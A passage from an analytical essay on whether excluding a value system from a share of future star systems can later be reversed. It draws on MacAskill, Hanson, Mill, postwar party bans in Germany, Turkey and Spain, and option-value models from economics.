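*Withholding* means keeping the share unallocated. If a later assembly finds that an earlier one misjudged the community, it can hand over the ten systems without taking anything from anyone. *Reallocation* means giving the share to others, so a later assembly has to find ten systems among those that already have owners. *Eradication* means that the value system's holders or its ideas disappear, so a later assembly may have nobody left to give the systems to.

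None of the options before the assembly goes as far as eradication, but exclusion could lead to it without anyone intending it. A community with no lasting resources of its own depends on other people's, and its children may gradually abandon its beliefs until nobody holds them. Rulers have also eradicated value systems on purpose. Forethought's essay on path-dependence cites the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, which Pope Innocent III launched to eliminate the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe.

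The table shows how much the difference matters for the second community in the earlier model, whose value system has a 50% chance of being acceptable. A lasting share is worth 10 if the value system is acceptable and −40 if it isn't. The values of s are invented.

| What follows the refusal | s | Value of excluding | Admitting is better if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | 0.9 | 4.5 | 97.5% |
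| Reallocation | 0.4 | 2 | 85% |
| Eradication | 0.05 | 0.25 | about 76% |

If recall would succeed nine times in ten, admitting this community is worth 3. The assembly should then exclude the community if the systems will stay empty, but admit it if they will go to someone else. A member who says that exclusion is irreversible may be right if the systems will go to someone else, but wrong if they will stay empty.

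### The people who got the systems instead

After reallocation, the assembly can grant late admission only by taking systems back from their new owners. Weapons, distance and descendants who have never lived anywhere else would protect those owners just as much as they would have protected the community. In the earlier example of a 100-member assembly, if the ten new seats go to the new owners, late admission needs 74 votes out of 110, the same number that recall would have needed.

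If star systems are easy to defend, MacAskill expects their initial distribution to strongly influence the final one, even if owners later sell or give away some of them. A finders-keepers rule would favour the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins, and an auction would favour the richest. Officials who design a formal procedure for allocating star systems will largely decide who holds power in the long run, though they may give it no thought.

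Late admission is still easier than recall in one respect. Recall requires taking ten particular systems from the community most determined to keep them, while late admission can usually use any ten, and some owners may part with theirs willingly. Suppose 100 other communities hold ten systems each, and each community has a 5 percent chance of being willing to sell or give up its share. The chance that at least one is willing is over 99 percent if they decide independently, but only 5 percent if they all think alike. A 1 percent levy on all 100 would also yield ten systems. Few owners would go to war over 1 percent, although they might worry about how many more claimants would follow.

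After reallocation, s therefore depends heavily on how varied the owners' values are. If an assembly gives shares only to communities that resemble its majority, there will be few owners who might later help someone it refused.

### Nobody to argue the case

If only owners of star systems get seats in the assembly, the excluded community will have none when the assembly reviews the exclusion. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people feel pressure to justify their views to those who disagree. A dictator feels no such pressure and never has to hear an opposing view. An assembly made up entirely of owners who benefited from the exclusion may feel little pressure either.

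In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill described how an opinion can keep its followers after they stop expressing it openly. England no longer put heretics to death, and he thought its remaining legal penalties were too light to destroy any opinion. Social stigma was more effective at silencing people. It "kills no one, roots out no opinions", but it leads people to disguise what they think or stop trying to spread it. Mill believed this did the most harm to people who were not heretics, because they became afraid to follow an argument wherever it led. Bad heresies also survived because nobody discussed them openly enough to refute them. The assembly's community could likewise last for centuries after a refusal while everyone else learned almost nothing about it.

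People outside an excluded group sometimes object to its exclusion, but their objections may not help the group much. A West German decree let the state bar radicals, mainly from the left, from public jobs. *The Consequences of Punishing Political Ideologies in Democracies* reports that citizens who opposed these bans were more likely to support the emerging Green party. The controversy may have helped the Greens without bringing the radicals themselves to power.

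### Rulers who never change their minds

Many past exclusions ended because new people came to power. MacAskill's essay describes several technologies that could prevent such changes of power. As discussed earlier, an admitted community could use them to keep its share, but the people who refused a community could also use them to keep it out.

The simplest way an exclusion could become harder to reverse is for people to live longer. Death has always limited how long any set of values persists. If medicine could stop ageing, or if people could live on as digital minds, those who voted for the exclusion might also sit on every later review. MacAskill adds that long-lived rulers would have more reason to hold on to power, since they could enjoy its benefits for much longer. They would not need any ideological ambition to resist change.

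Rulers who do die could still design successors who agree with them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way, and that it could stop once people can choose the preferences of the AIs they build and the children they have. Well-meaning parents who wanted their children to share their horror of the community could have the same effect as a dictator.

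People may also become able to make their own convictions permanent. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of a faith whatever the evidence. MacAskill also imagines strong social pressure on ordinary people to permanently abhor whatever views their society finds repugnant. Most of the assembly already abhor the first community, and a member who declined to make the feeling permanent might look like a sympathiser. Some modifications would also remove the desire to reverse them. A person who chooses to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, will not later choose to stop.

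Finally, rulers could have AI systems enforce a constitution, using the methods described earlier for treaties. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution requires. A clause requiring every settlement to give children the available medical care would exclude the first community without mentioning it. MacAskill warns that a society might at first commit itself only to minimal moral norms and still end up in a much more thorough lock-in.

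The constitution would affect s directly, because a later assembly could see the mistake and be unable to correct it. The other technologies might prevent the assembly from seeing the mistake at all. The model doesn't cover this possibility, because in it the assembly learns the truth. If a later assembly has a 50 percent chance of recognising a wrongful exclusion, and a 90 percent chance of correcting one it recognises, the overall chance of correction is 45 percent.

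Admitting the community now might not solve this problem. If later members make their abhorrence permanent, they will want to take back the community's share whether or not the community deserves to keep it. In that case, admission helps an acceptable community only if its share is also hard to take back.

MacAskill is not confident that these technologies will arrive. But he expects the variance in the possible value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

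### Hanson's doubts about lock-in

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson disputes an earlier version of this argument, from MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He objects that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and stops anyone from deviating. In the other, many powers compete until the fittest values become the most common.

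Hanson argues that immortality is not enough for a takeover, because it is easy to imagine a world of many competing immortals. It is also not enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it gets altered and eventually stops working. Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close to producing permanent rule. In that scenario, which he was sceptical of, a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity. He thinks even a power that ruled Earth's civilization for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

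The 2025 essay answers some of this. Rulers could bring back an earlier AI to check for drift, whereas firms and nations can't bring back their founders. If defence has the advantage over attack, values could also persist without any one power taking over the world. Firms and nations have changed partly because of rivals, new inventions and new generations of members, and MacAskill expects all of these pressures to weaken. It remains uncertain whether anyone could design checks that worked for millions of years.

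If Hanson is right that values will keep changing, exclusions will be less permanent than MacAskill fears. But the changes raise s only if they bring the rulers closer to the truth about the community. Rulers whose values drift at random might come to admire the community, but they might also stop caring whether anyone had treated it unjustly.

MacAskill's book proposed limiting competition between cultures so that humanity would have time to reflect before it settled on any values. Hanson's other criticism is that a central power strong enough to do this would probably make values converge faster than competition would. An assembly that decides which value systems may have a share of the future is such a power. Hanson also suspects that many people favour such limits because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

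Without an assembly, nobody could vote to exclude the community, and no single constitution would bind everyone. But in an open race for a thousand star systems, a few million people might well end up with none. That would exclude them too, and no institution would exist to review the result.

### Does truth survive persecution?

In *On Liberty*, Mill called it a pleasant falsehood, refuted by all experience, that truth always survives persecution. He was responding to Samuel Johnson, who had held that persecution is an ordeal through which truth ought to pass and always passes successfully. Some supporters of an exclusion may reassure themselves with a similar argument, that a value system will return if it deserves to.

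Mill wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and that the authorities put it down each time. His examples include Arnold of Brescia, Savonarola, the Lollards, the Hussites and the Albigensians (the Cathars MacAskill mentions). Even after Luther, rulers rooted out Protestantism in Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire. Mill thought that persecution had succeeded wherever rulers kept it up, unless the heretics were too strong. By his account, the Romans could have destroyed Christianity, but they persecuted it only occasionally, with long intervals in which it could spread. According to Ryan (1974), in *J.S. Mill*, some reviewers objected to this claim because it suggested that God might have abandoned his own revelation.

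Mill's list slightly overstates the success of persecution, because it includes the Waldensians, who still have a church in Italy. But he needed only some successful persecutions to refute Johnson, and the Cathars alone are a strong example.

Mill did allow truth one advantage, which is that people will generally rediscover a true opinion over the ages, even if persecutors extinguish it several times. He thought it would eventually reappear in favourable circumstances and grow too strong to suppress.

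Even if an excluded value system later returns, it may be too late to restore what persecutors interrupted. Mill's most striking example of a sincere persecutor is the emperor Marcus Aurelius, a wise and gentle ruler who believed that Christianity would dissolve Roman society. The empire accepted the religion under Constantine, more than 130 years after Marcus died. Mill thought it tragic that Marcus had not adopted it himself, because Christianity might then have developed very differently. A community that is admitted after centuries of exclusion may no longer hold the values that an earlier assembly wrongly refused.

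### Rediscovery without resources

Rediscovering an excluded value system can easily restore it as an opinion, since any number of people can hold the same opinion at once. This does less to restore the share of resources its holders would have had, because star systems that belong to one community are not available to another.

Suppose the first community dies out, and ten thousand years later a few philosophers conclude that it was right about hardship. If they persuade the owners of existing systems, those owners can live by the rediscovered creed without giving anything up. The Roman empire became Christian in roughly this way, when the people who already controlled it converted. But if the philosophers persuade only a small following, they are in the original community's position, except that no unclaimed systems remain for them to ask for.

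Rediscovery is also less certain for a value system than for a truth. If the community's aims are correct, later thinkers may arrive at them by argument, as Mill expected. But perhaps a better-informed civilization would have admitted the community only because its members deserved room to live in their own way. Later thinkers could then rediscover the principle that should have protected the community, but not its members or their customs.

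Mill's optimism also depends on new people continuing to think for themselves and on persecution sometimes easing. Designed successors would remove the first condition, and an AI-enforced constitution could remove the second. A civilization with both such successors and such a constitution might never rediscover what it had suppressed, or might rediscover it many times without being able to act on it.

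### The German Communist Party

In August 1956, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court banned the Communist Party of Germany (KPD), dissolving it, confiscating its assets and prohibiting any successor. The German parliament's research service reports in *Nachfolgeorganisationen von SRP und KPD* (2013) that membership fell from about 70,000 before the ban to about 12,000 in the late 1950s and between 6,000 and 7,000 by 1964. It also reports that courts convicted 3,698 people of political offences between 1956 and 1966, most of them probably communists or sympathisers.

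East Germany helped the party survive underground by giving it money, printing its leaflets and sheltering its leaders. An excluded community would have no such refuge in a civilization whose members all agreed to exclude it. Hook relied on the same point in his argument about resistance to a worldwide communist government.

The exclusion ended after 12 years because leading politicians no longer thought it necessary. Relations with the Soviet bloc were beginning to improve, and in October 1967 the country's interior ministers declared that a new communist party would be lawful if it kept to the constitution. Parliament relaxed the criminal law and passed an amnesty in 1968. That September, members of the underground KPD founded the German Communist Party (DKP). The 1956 ban remained in force, so the DKP could not become the KPD's legal successor.

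This late admission restored very little. The KPD had won 5.7 percent of the vote in 1949, while the DKP never won more than 0.3 percent in a federal election. The ban probably explains only a small part of the difference, because the KPD's vote had already fallen to 2.2 percent in 1953, three years before the court ruled (Casal Bértoa and Bourne 2015, *Prescribing Democracy?*).

### Turkey's Welfare Party

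The Islamist Welfare Party won 21.4 percent of the vote in Turkey's 1995 election and led a government for about a year. The Constitutional Court banned it in 1998 for activities against secularism. Its politicians moved to the new Virtue Party, which won 15.4 percent in 1999 before the court banned it in 2001. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had been Welfare's mayor of Istanbul, then founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP) with his allies. In 2002, it won 34 percent of the vote but nearly 66 percent of the seats, because a 10 percent threshold kept many smaller parties out of parliament.

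Andrew O'Donohue and Cem Tecimer, in Verfassungsblog's *Why Party Bans Often Don't Work* (2024), compare Turkey's party bans to a game of whack-a-mole. The bans may have changed the successor parties, since the AKP called itself conservative and democratic rather than Islamist. But they also made Erdoğan more popular with some religious voters, who saw his imprisonment as an attempt to silence them. In 2008, six of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges voted to close the AKP, one fewer than the law required. O'Donohue and Tecimer argue that this attempt also backfired, by helping the AKP win a 2010 referendum that gave the elected government more influence over judicial appointments.

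Welfare's supporters had advantages that most excluded groups would lack. They numbered in the millions, kept the vote, and soon had a similar party on the ballot. Seats in parliament also came up for election every few years, so the AKP could win a majority in 2002 without asking anyone to leave before the end of a term. Owners of a share of the future face no regular election. If the ten star systems changed hands every five years, reallocation might be almost as easy to reverse as withholding.

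An exclusion that is easy to reverse has its own danger. O'Donohue and Tecimer write that Turkish democracy has eroded significantly under the AKP, although they think the attempt to ban the party accelerated the decline. The judges who banned its predecessors may have had some reason to fear what would follow. In the model, s applies only to exclusions that deserve reversal. Let u be the chance that a later assembly wrongly gives a lasting share to an unacceptable community that its predecessors refused. Exclusion is then worth

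psa − (1 − p)ub

With the second community's numbers and s at 0.9, this is 4.5 − 20u. Once u exceeds 22.5 percent, an exclusion that is easy to undo is worth less than a permanent one.

### What comparative studies find

Germany is usually cited as a case where banning a party worked, and Turkey as one where it failed. Researchers have only recently begun to look for general patterns. Schmotz and Gerschewski say in *Is Militant Democracy Effective?* that there is remarkably little systematic evidence on whether party bans strengthen democracy. More is known about how bans affect votes and governments.

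Casal Bértoa and Bourne compared Germany, Spain and Turkey and found that banning a significant party usually makes voting less stable, reduces the number of parties and changes which coalitions are possible. The effects were small or absent when the party had few voters or when a successor appeared quickly.

In Spain's Basque Country, courts banned Batasuna, the political wing of the armed group ETA, and several parties linked to it. At the 2009 regional election, nearly 9 percent of ballots were spoiled, up from the usual half a percent or so, after one banned party told its supporters to use an unofficial ballot paper. Without these parties in parliament, the Socialists could form a government with support from the conservatives. But the movement survived the ban, and by 2012 it was legal again and won about 25 percent of the vote as part of a coalition, while the moderate nationalists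 returned to power.

*Party Bans* (Arenas, 2021) compares places where the ban on Batasuna lasted for different lengths of time. The party could not contest local elections anywhere in the Basque Country in 2003, but in 2007 the ban applied only in some municipalities, and in 2011 it was legal everywhere. Support for the party fell where the ban had lasted longer. This fits Mill's view that persecution works better the longer rulers keep it up, although the ban was far milder than the persecution he had in mind.

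Judging by the broadest evidence, exclusions often seem to be reversible. Kao and Weigand's *The After Party* (2026) compiles a database of 1,357 party bans in 120 countries since 1900. Most of the bans were incomplete, meaning that the party could come back in some form. In mature democracies, a ban had no effect on the vote for the banned party's wider faction, while autocrats diverted about half of that vote. On average, a ban made the faction more likely to be in government.

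These findings are compatible, because Arenas measured support for one party and Kao and Weigand measured support for everyone who stood for similar things. A ban can ruin an organisation while its voters move to the nearest substitute. Kao and Weigand also find that other parties change their platforms to attract these voters, which helps explain how a banned faction ends up closer to power.

In Lower Saxony, for example, the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party won 11 percent of the vote in 1951, and the Federal Constitutional Court banned it the next year. According to the parliament's research service, more moderate right-wing parties then competed for its voters by adopting some of its positions and recruiting some of its former officials. No successful successor party emerged, but in 1955 one of those more moderate parties, the German Party, supplied the state's prime minister.

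An excluded value system might return in the same way, through owners who take up some of its aims. This would not require transferring star systems or voting to overturn the original refusal. But the owners would probably adopt only the aims that suited them, and the community would still have no share.

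## What could be learned about a value system, and does waiting teach it?

The earlier model of the two votes assumes that the assembly learns the truth about a community soon after voting, whichever way it votes. But a real assembly could wait a thousand years and learn nothing more about the community. The quasi-option value would then be zero, even if the assembly could easily undo its decision.

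The members who abhor the first community could be wrong about it in several ways. They may misjudge how its people would behave with ten star systems, such as whether they would keep treaties or let dissenters leave. They may misjudge what it is like to live there. People who survive a hard childhood may have a contentment that the assembly's citizens lack, or they may only say so because complaining would disgrace them. Or members may know all this and still be wrong about whether such a life is worth the deaths of the children who do not survive it. That would be a mistake about moral truths if they exist, and otherwise about what the members themselves would prefer after thinking it through.

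Time alone corrects none of these mistakes. Someone has to observe the community, study its members' experiences, or work through the moral arguments.

### What moral information is worth

Decision theorists usually calculate the value of information about facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) extends the method to moral questions. It defines *moral information* as anything that, once acquired, should change a person's confidence in some fundamental moral claim, so arguments and experiences both count. The value of such information is how much it improves the person's best decision on average, where the person weighs each moral view by how likely they think it is to be right.

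In one example, the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give away. If she spends it on preventing malaria, it will provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. If she spends it on campaigns against battery cages, 380 million hens will each spend a year outside a cage. She is 99 percent sure that the hens' cage-free years have no moral value, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that each is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If so, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million human years. On average they are worth 38,000, so she should choose malaria. If she could learn the truth first, she would have a 1 percent chance of switching and gaining 3.7 million years. Learning the truth is therefore worth 37,000 years to her, or $3.7 million at the malaria program's price of $100 a year.

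The value falls quickly if her source can be wrong. If she consults the philosophical literature and its answer is right 90 percent of the time, that answer is worth about $2.3 million. At 75 percent it is worth about $300,000, and at 70 percent it is worth nothing, because she would choose malaria whatever the answer was.

The assembly would face similar cut-offs. With the stakes used for the second community, a lasting share is worth giving only if the community has more than an 80 percent chance of being acceptable. The assembly initially puts that chance at 50 percent, so an inquiry that is right 80 percent of the time or less could never justify late admission. An inquiry that is right 90 percent of the time is worth half as much as one that is always right. For the first community, whose initial chance is 10 percent, the inquiry would have to be right more than 97 percent of the time.

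MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people estimate their chance of learning by looking at how much moral research they have done, how often it changed their minds, and how much those changes mattered. A civilization could examine its own past reversals in the same way. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that such changes of mind might be signs of overconfidence. MacAskill and colleagues agree that people probably often give new moral arguments too much weight, but add that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also stop people from changing their minds when they should.

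### Do people who reflect end up agreeing?

If careful thinkers reach very different conclusions, a later assembly's opinion may be different but no better. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider it unlikely that, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

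People with very different outlooks already agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom, which is one reason to expect convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that these are useful for almost any aim, so the agreement may end once a civilization has plenty of them and has to decide what to do with them. People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

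Moral progress is another possible reason. Over the last few centuries, opinion in much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy. But people with modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. Even if they are right, what caused past progress may not cause more of it. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting and striking, but animals such as chickens cannot do either.

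Better reflection is a stronger reason for optimism. Much moral disagreement rests on disputes about facts, or on errors of reasoning that people would recognise if shown them. Advanced AI could resolve many of these disputes and errors, and could show people how their views might develop over millions of years of thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this would help, but they doubt that most people would want to follow the advice of a future self they found alien.

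Altruists might come to control more resources in two ways. First, as people grow richer, they may run out of selfish uses for their money, and even a weak wish to do good would then direct most of it. But billionaires now give away only about 6 percent of what their wealth could earn each year, and some selfish wants, such as owning more galaxies than a rival, have no limit. Second, patient people may save more and have more children than others, but they can be devoted to a mistaken ideology.

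An online essay, *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, gives another reason to expect some convergence. Policies based on a false picture of the world tend to fail, and people who are paying attention abandon them. The essay's example is China's government advising Cuba's to introduce market reforms. But its author doubts that any argument could persuade everyone. Without being wrong about any fact, someone who cares only about reducing suffering could consistently prefer an empty universe, and someone who thinks the joys of life outweigh its sorrows could prefer a full one.

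### Two routes to disagreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence applies whether or not *moral realism* is true, that is, whether or not moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If it is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as strange, and they might fail to act on it. If moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, many will avoid learning truths that would require them to give up a great deal. If moral beliefs don't, people may accept the truth and carry on as before.

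If there are no such truths, as *antirealists* hold, people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same conclusion. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They still have to decide which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently, and ordinary human preferences are far too vague to settle this. They also have to decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions.

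Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument requires more agreement than the assembly needs. They argue that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so small disagreements could lose most of it. The assembly has to answer one question about ten star systems, and people with different ideals can give the same answer, as they do when they condemn slavery for different reasons. The realist half of the argument also concerns whether successors would act on the truth more than whether they could find it.

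Antirealism is a more serious problem for quasi-option value. Suppose a better-informed civilization would reject an exclusion after one careful course of reflection but confirm it after another, equally careful one. A later assembly would then have no single answer to discover, and the members' estimate that they have a one in ten chance of being wrong would no longer have a clear meaning. Waiting could still teach the assembly facts about behaviour and experience.

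### A preference for larger menus

Members of a later assembly might also want to admit the community because their values had changed, even if they had learned nothing. The formal theory of flexibility does not distinguish such a change from learning.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a menu now and one item from it later. Someone with a preference for flexibility ranks a menu at least as high as any smaller menu it contains. They may strictly prefer a menu with fish and steak to one with only fish or only steak, though someone certain to want steak would gain nothing from the fish.

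Kreps proves that such a person chooses as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. The proof needs one further condition: if adding certain items to a menu is worthless, adding them must still be worthless after the menu has grown in other ways. The value of a menu A is then

V(A) = sum over s of [max over x in A of U(x, s)]

where each s is a possible future taste and U(x, s) is the value of item x to someone with that taste. The formula resembles E[max(P, D)], the value of waiting for news about a tract of land, but with possible tastes in place of possible facts.

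A person's choice of menu therefore reveals little about why they want it. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) states that existing models of this kind cannot separate tastes from beliefs about how likely each taste is. An unlikely taste that matters a great deal can lead to the same choices as a likely one that matters little. In 1992, Kreps reinterpreted his theorem as a model of contingencies that people cannot foresee, and *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini) extended it. An assembly that wants to keep late admission possible might expect to learn something, expect its values to change, or suspect that it has overlooked a possibility.

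### Preferences that nobody can predict

Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, asked whether people should use less of a natural resource because later generations might value it more. In their first model, the resource is a fixed stock of something like oil. At an unknown date, the benefit people get from using it will permanently rise by a proportion α, with probability q, or fall by a proportion β. On average, the benefit is then multiplied by

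Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β)

If the present generation expects later generations to value the oil the same on average (Γ = 1), as it would with equal chances of a 50 percent rise and a 50 percent fall in that value, it should use the oil as if preferences would never change. It has a reason to conserve more only if it expects later generations to value the oil more on average (Γ > 1).

This is consistent with the 1974 result, in which uncertainty about the future value of wild land was itself a reason to wait. The owner of wild land will build or preserve depending on the news, but the news in the oil model changes no decision. A generation that gets twice the benefit from every barrel will still use the remaining stock at the same pace, because all uses have become more valuable in the same proportion.

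In a second model, people value both a standing forest and the timber they can take from it, and only the value of the standing forest will change. Later generations would keep different amounts of forest depending on what they came to value. Beltratti and colleagues find that uncertainty about this change can lead the present generation to preserve either more or less forest, and that it preserves less if a rise in value is improbable. The working paper *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) emphasised the other possibility, that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful motive for conservation.

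The assembly therefore can't justify keeping its options open just by pointing out that its successors may like the community more, because they may also like it less. Beltratti and colleagues use the same equations for a change of taste between generations and for the discovery that part of the environment has a medical use, although only the discovery involves learning.

### Successors who simply want something else

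The planner in these models accepts whatever preferences later generations turn out to have. That is sensible for oil or scenery, which later generations will use themselves, but harder to accept when the preferences are about how other people's children should live. If the assembly's successors came to enjoy cruelty, they would value the power to admit cruel communities, but the present assembly would have no reason of its own to leave them that power.

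Suppose the assembly excludes the second community and late admission would succeed nine times in ten. If successors will favour the community only when they have learned that its values are acceptable, the exclusion is worth 4.5, as before. Suppose instead that opinion drifts at random, so that successors have an even chance of favouring the community whether or not it is acceptable. The exclusion is then worth −6.75 by the present assembly's standards, and making late admission impossible would be better. Keeping late admission possible is worthwhile only if the chance that successors will learn rather than drift is above 60 percent.

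There may be good reasons to leave successors some freedom even if nobody ever learns anything, but such reasons are not part of quasi-option value. One is that the present assembly's values are also partly a result of drift, and its members are glad their ancestors did not bind them. Another is that later generations will have to live with the decision, so perhaps they should be free to make it. These reasons also don't favour either vote, because successors might want to remove a community that the present assembly admitted just as much as they might want to admit one that it refused.

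A possible test for learning is whether the present members would accept the later view if they heard the reasons for it. They probably would if someone discovered that the community's adults were secretly in constant distress, but they would not if opinion had changed only because one side had more children. The test can fail, however. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that some ideas may be so catchy that almost anyone who considers them will adopt them, true or not.

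The history of moral change is also hard to interpret. One reader of the essay on moral endpoints replied that moral progress is mostly adaptation to material circumstances, and that societies condemned slavery once they were rich enough to do without it. If so, abolition is weaker evidence than it seems that civilizations learn about morality.

### Facts that appear only after admission

In *On Liberty*, Mill called for "different experiments of living", so that people could prove the worth of various ways of life in practice. An excluded community can carry out part of such an experiment, since its adults can live austerely and others can ask them about it. But it lives under laws that require parents to accept medical care for their children, so nobody can see what its own society would be like. Mill allowed such experiments only if they did not injure others, and he did not apply his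 principle of liberty to children.

Recent models of how quickly to adopt artificial intelligence depend on the same distinction between learning by waiting and learning by use. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), society learns about a technology's risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt it gradually. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) points out that in this model time alone brings the information, as if researchers could test the technology in a laboratory. Gans studies harms that only real use reveals. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples.

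In Gans's model, the chance of discovering that a technology is harmful equals the proportion of society's possible uses that have adopted it. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and does damage of 50 in each if it is harmful. The planner gives the second period 90 percent of the weight of the first. The best policy is then:

- with no learning, adopt if the chance of harm is below 20 percent
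- with learning from use and easy reversal, adopt fully if the chance is below about 32 percent
- with learning from use and no reversal, adopt fully only if the chance is below about 12 percent, and partly if it is between 12 and 23 percent

A planner who thinks a technology has a 30 percent chance of causing harm expects to lose from the first period of use. If adoption is reversible, it is still worthwhile, because the planner will learn whether to continue. If adoption is irreversible, learning and caution conflict, and a moderately worried planner does best to adopt the technology on a limited scale.

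The assembly's vote on the second community can turn on the same point. Suppose that recall succeeds nine times in ten and late admission always succeeds. The values of the two votes are then:

| When the truth emerges | Admission | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| After either vote | 3 | 5 |
| Only after admission | 3 | 0 |

In the second row, late admission is as easy as it could be, but no later assembly has a reason to admit the value system. If the truth always emerges after admission, exclusion is better only if the truth emerges after exclusion more than 60 percent of the time.

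Admission may fail to reveal the truth too. Return to the case where late admission succeeds only one time in ten, and let ℓ be the chance that the truth emerges, which is now the same after either vote. The votes are worth:

- admission: 3ℓ − 1.5(1 − ℓ)
- exclusion: 0.5ℓ

The −1.5 is the earlier model's value for admission without learning. Admission is better only if ℓ exceeds 0.375, even though recall is far easier than late admission.

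These figures leave out the harm that an unacceptable community does before recall. If only admission reveals the truth, admission stops being worthwhile once that harm exceeds about 6.7, a sixth of the loss from a permanent wrongful admission. The first community is a worse candidate for an experiment, because admitting it is still worth −2.6 even if nothing else would reveal the truth. Recall would have to work more than 97 percent of the time to justify admitting it, and that threshold does not account for any children who die before recall.

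### How much admission is enough to learn from?

In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a developer can release a product to a limited number of users to learn about its dangers. If m people use it, and κ is the smallest number that would make learning certain, the chance of learning is

(m/κ)^α

for any m below κ, where α is between 0 and 1. The closer α is to 0, the more a small trial reveals.

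Suppose α is one half and the assembly could be certain of learning the truth about a community only by giving it all ten systems. One system would then give a 32 percent chance of learning the truth, and two and a half systems a 50 percent chance. But if the important question is whether people raised in the community's way flourish, one system might reveal as much as ten. If the question is how the community treats weaker neighbours, even ten systems might reveal little until the community has neighbours it could conquer.

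Guerreiro and colleagues also allow long-run harm to differ from short-run harm, so even a large trial can mislead. The first settlers will probably be volunteers who believe in hardship, but their grandchildren will not have chosen it. An assembly that judged the community by its first fifty years would know little about those grandchildren.

A community, unlike a technology in Gans's model, can also hide its intentions. In that model, a period of use without visible harm always makes the planner more confident. But a community that knows the assembly can still recall its share has a reason to behave well whatever its aims. Suppose half of all unacceptable communities would conceal their aims for as long as recall was possible. A clean record would then raise the chance that the second community is acceptable from 50 percent to only 67 percent. A later assembly would need that chance to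 be 80 percent to let the community keep its share, so it should recall the share despite the clean record. A clean record would be enough only if the trial exposed at least three quarters of unacceptable communities.

Concealment is less of a problem with the first community, which openly says that it would let children die. The assembly could learn from a trial whether the survivors' lives are as good as they claim. But it could learn how the community would behave with a permanent share only after it was too late to take the share back.

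## Would those able to correct the mistake do so?

A right to undo a decision has value only if whoever holds it later will use it well. If the assembly's successors came to enjoy cruelty, for example, they might be able to recall a cruel community's share but not want to. The chances of recall and late admission, r and s, therefore depend on the character of later decision-makers as well as on weapons, distance and law. Researchers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with the larger choice of whether to preserve civilization at all.

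### The option value argument

According to the "option value argument", even people who doubt that humanity's future will contain more good than bad should want civilization to survive. Extinction is irreversible, but a surviving civilization can learn more about what is valuable and then decide whether to spread to other planets, or even whether to continue. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* attributes the argument to MacAskill. Survival keeps both choices open, as leaving land wild does in the 1974 result.

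In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the option not to settle space has value only if later people would decide better than the present generation, because they have better values, understand better what settlement would be like, or are more willing to act on moral grounds. A little progress would add nothing to the option's value, because later people would need to do well in all three respects at once to refrain from settling. They might have to resist strong economic incentives and stop every last group from setting out.

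People good enough to refrain from settling space would probably settle it fairly decently. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures under indifferent or malicious control, where nobody would use the option to refrain. They illustrate this with invented values for settling space, which vary with who is in control and with whether ideal reflection would lead us to a balanced view or to one on which preventing harm matters far more than creating good.

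| View after ideal reflection | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm matters most | −100 | −10 (0 if they can refrain) |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If the four combinations are equally likely, settlement is worth −3.75 on average without the option and −1.25 with it, so the option is worth 2.5. It would be worth 28.75 if indifferent people also refrained whenever settlement would do harm, so most of its potential value is lost because they don't.

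Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the option value of survival is "fairly moderate". In their model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option value is 0.07. It is larger for someone who is unsure which moral view is right and trusts later people to find out, but someone whose main doubt is whether later people will be altruistic gains nothing by leaving the decision to them.

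### Least useful where most needed

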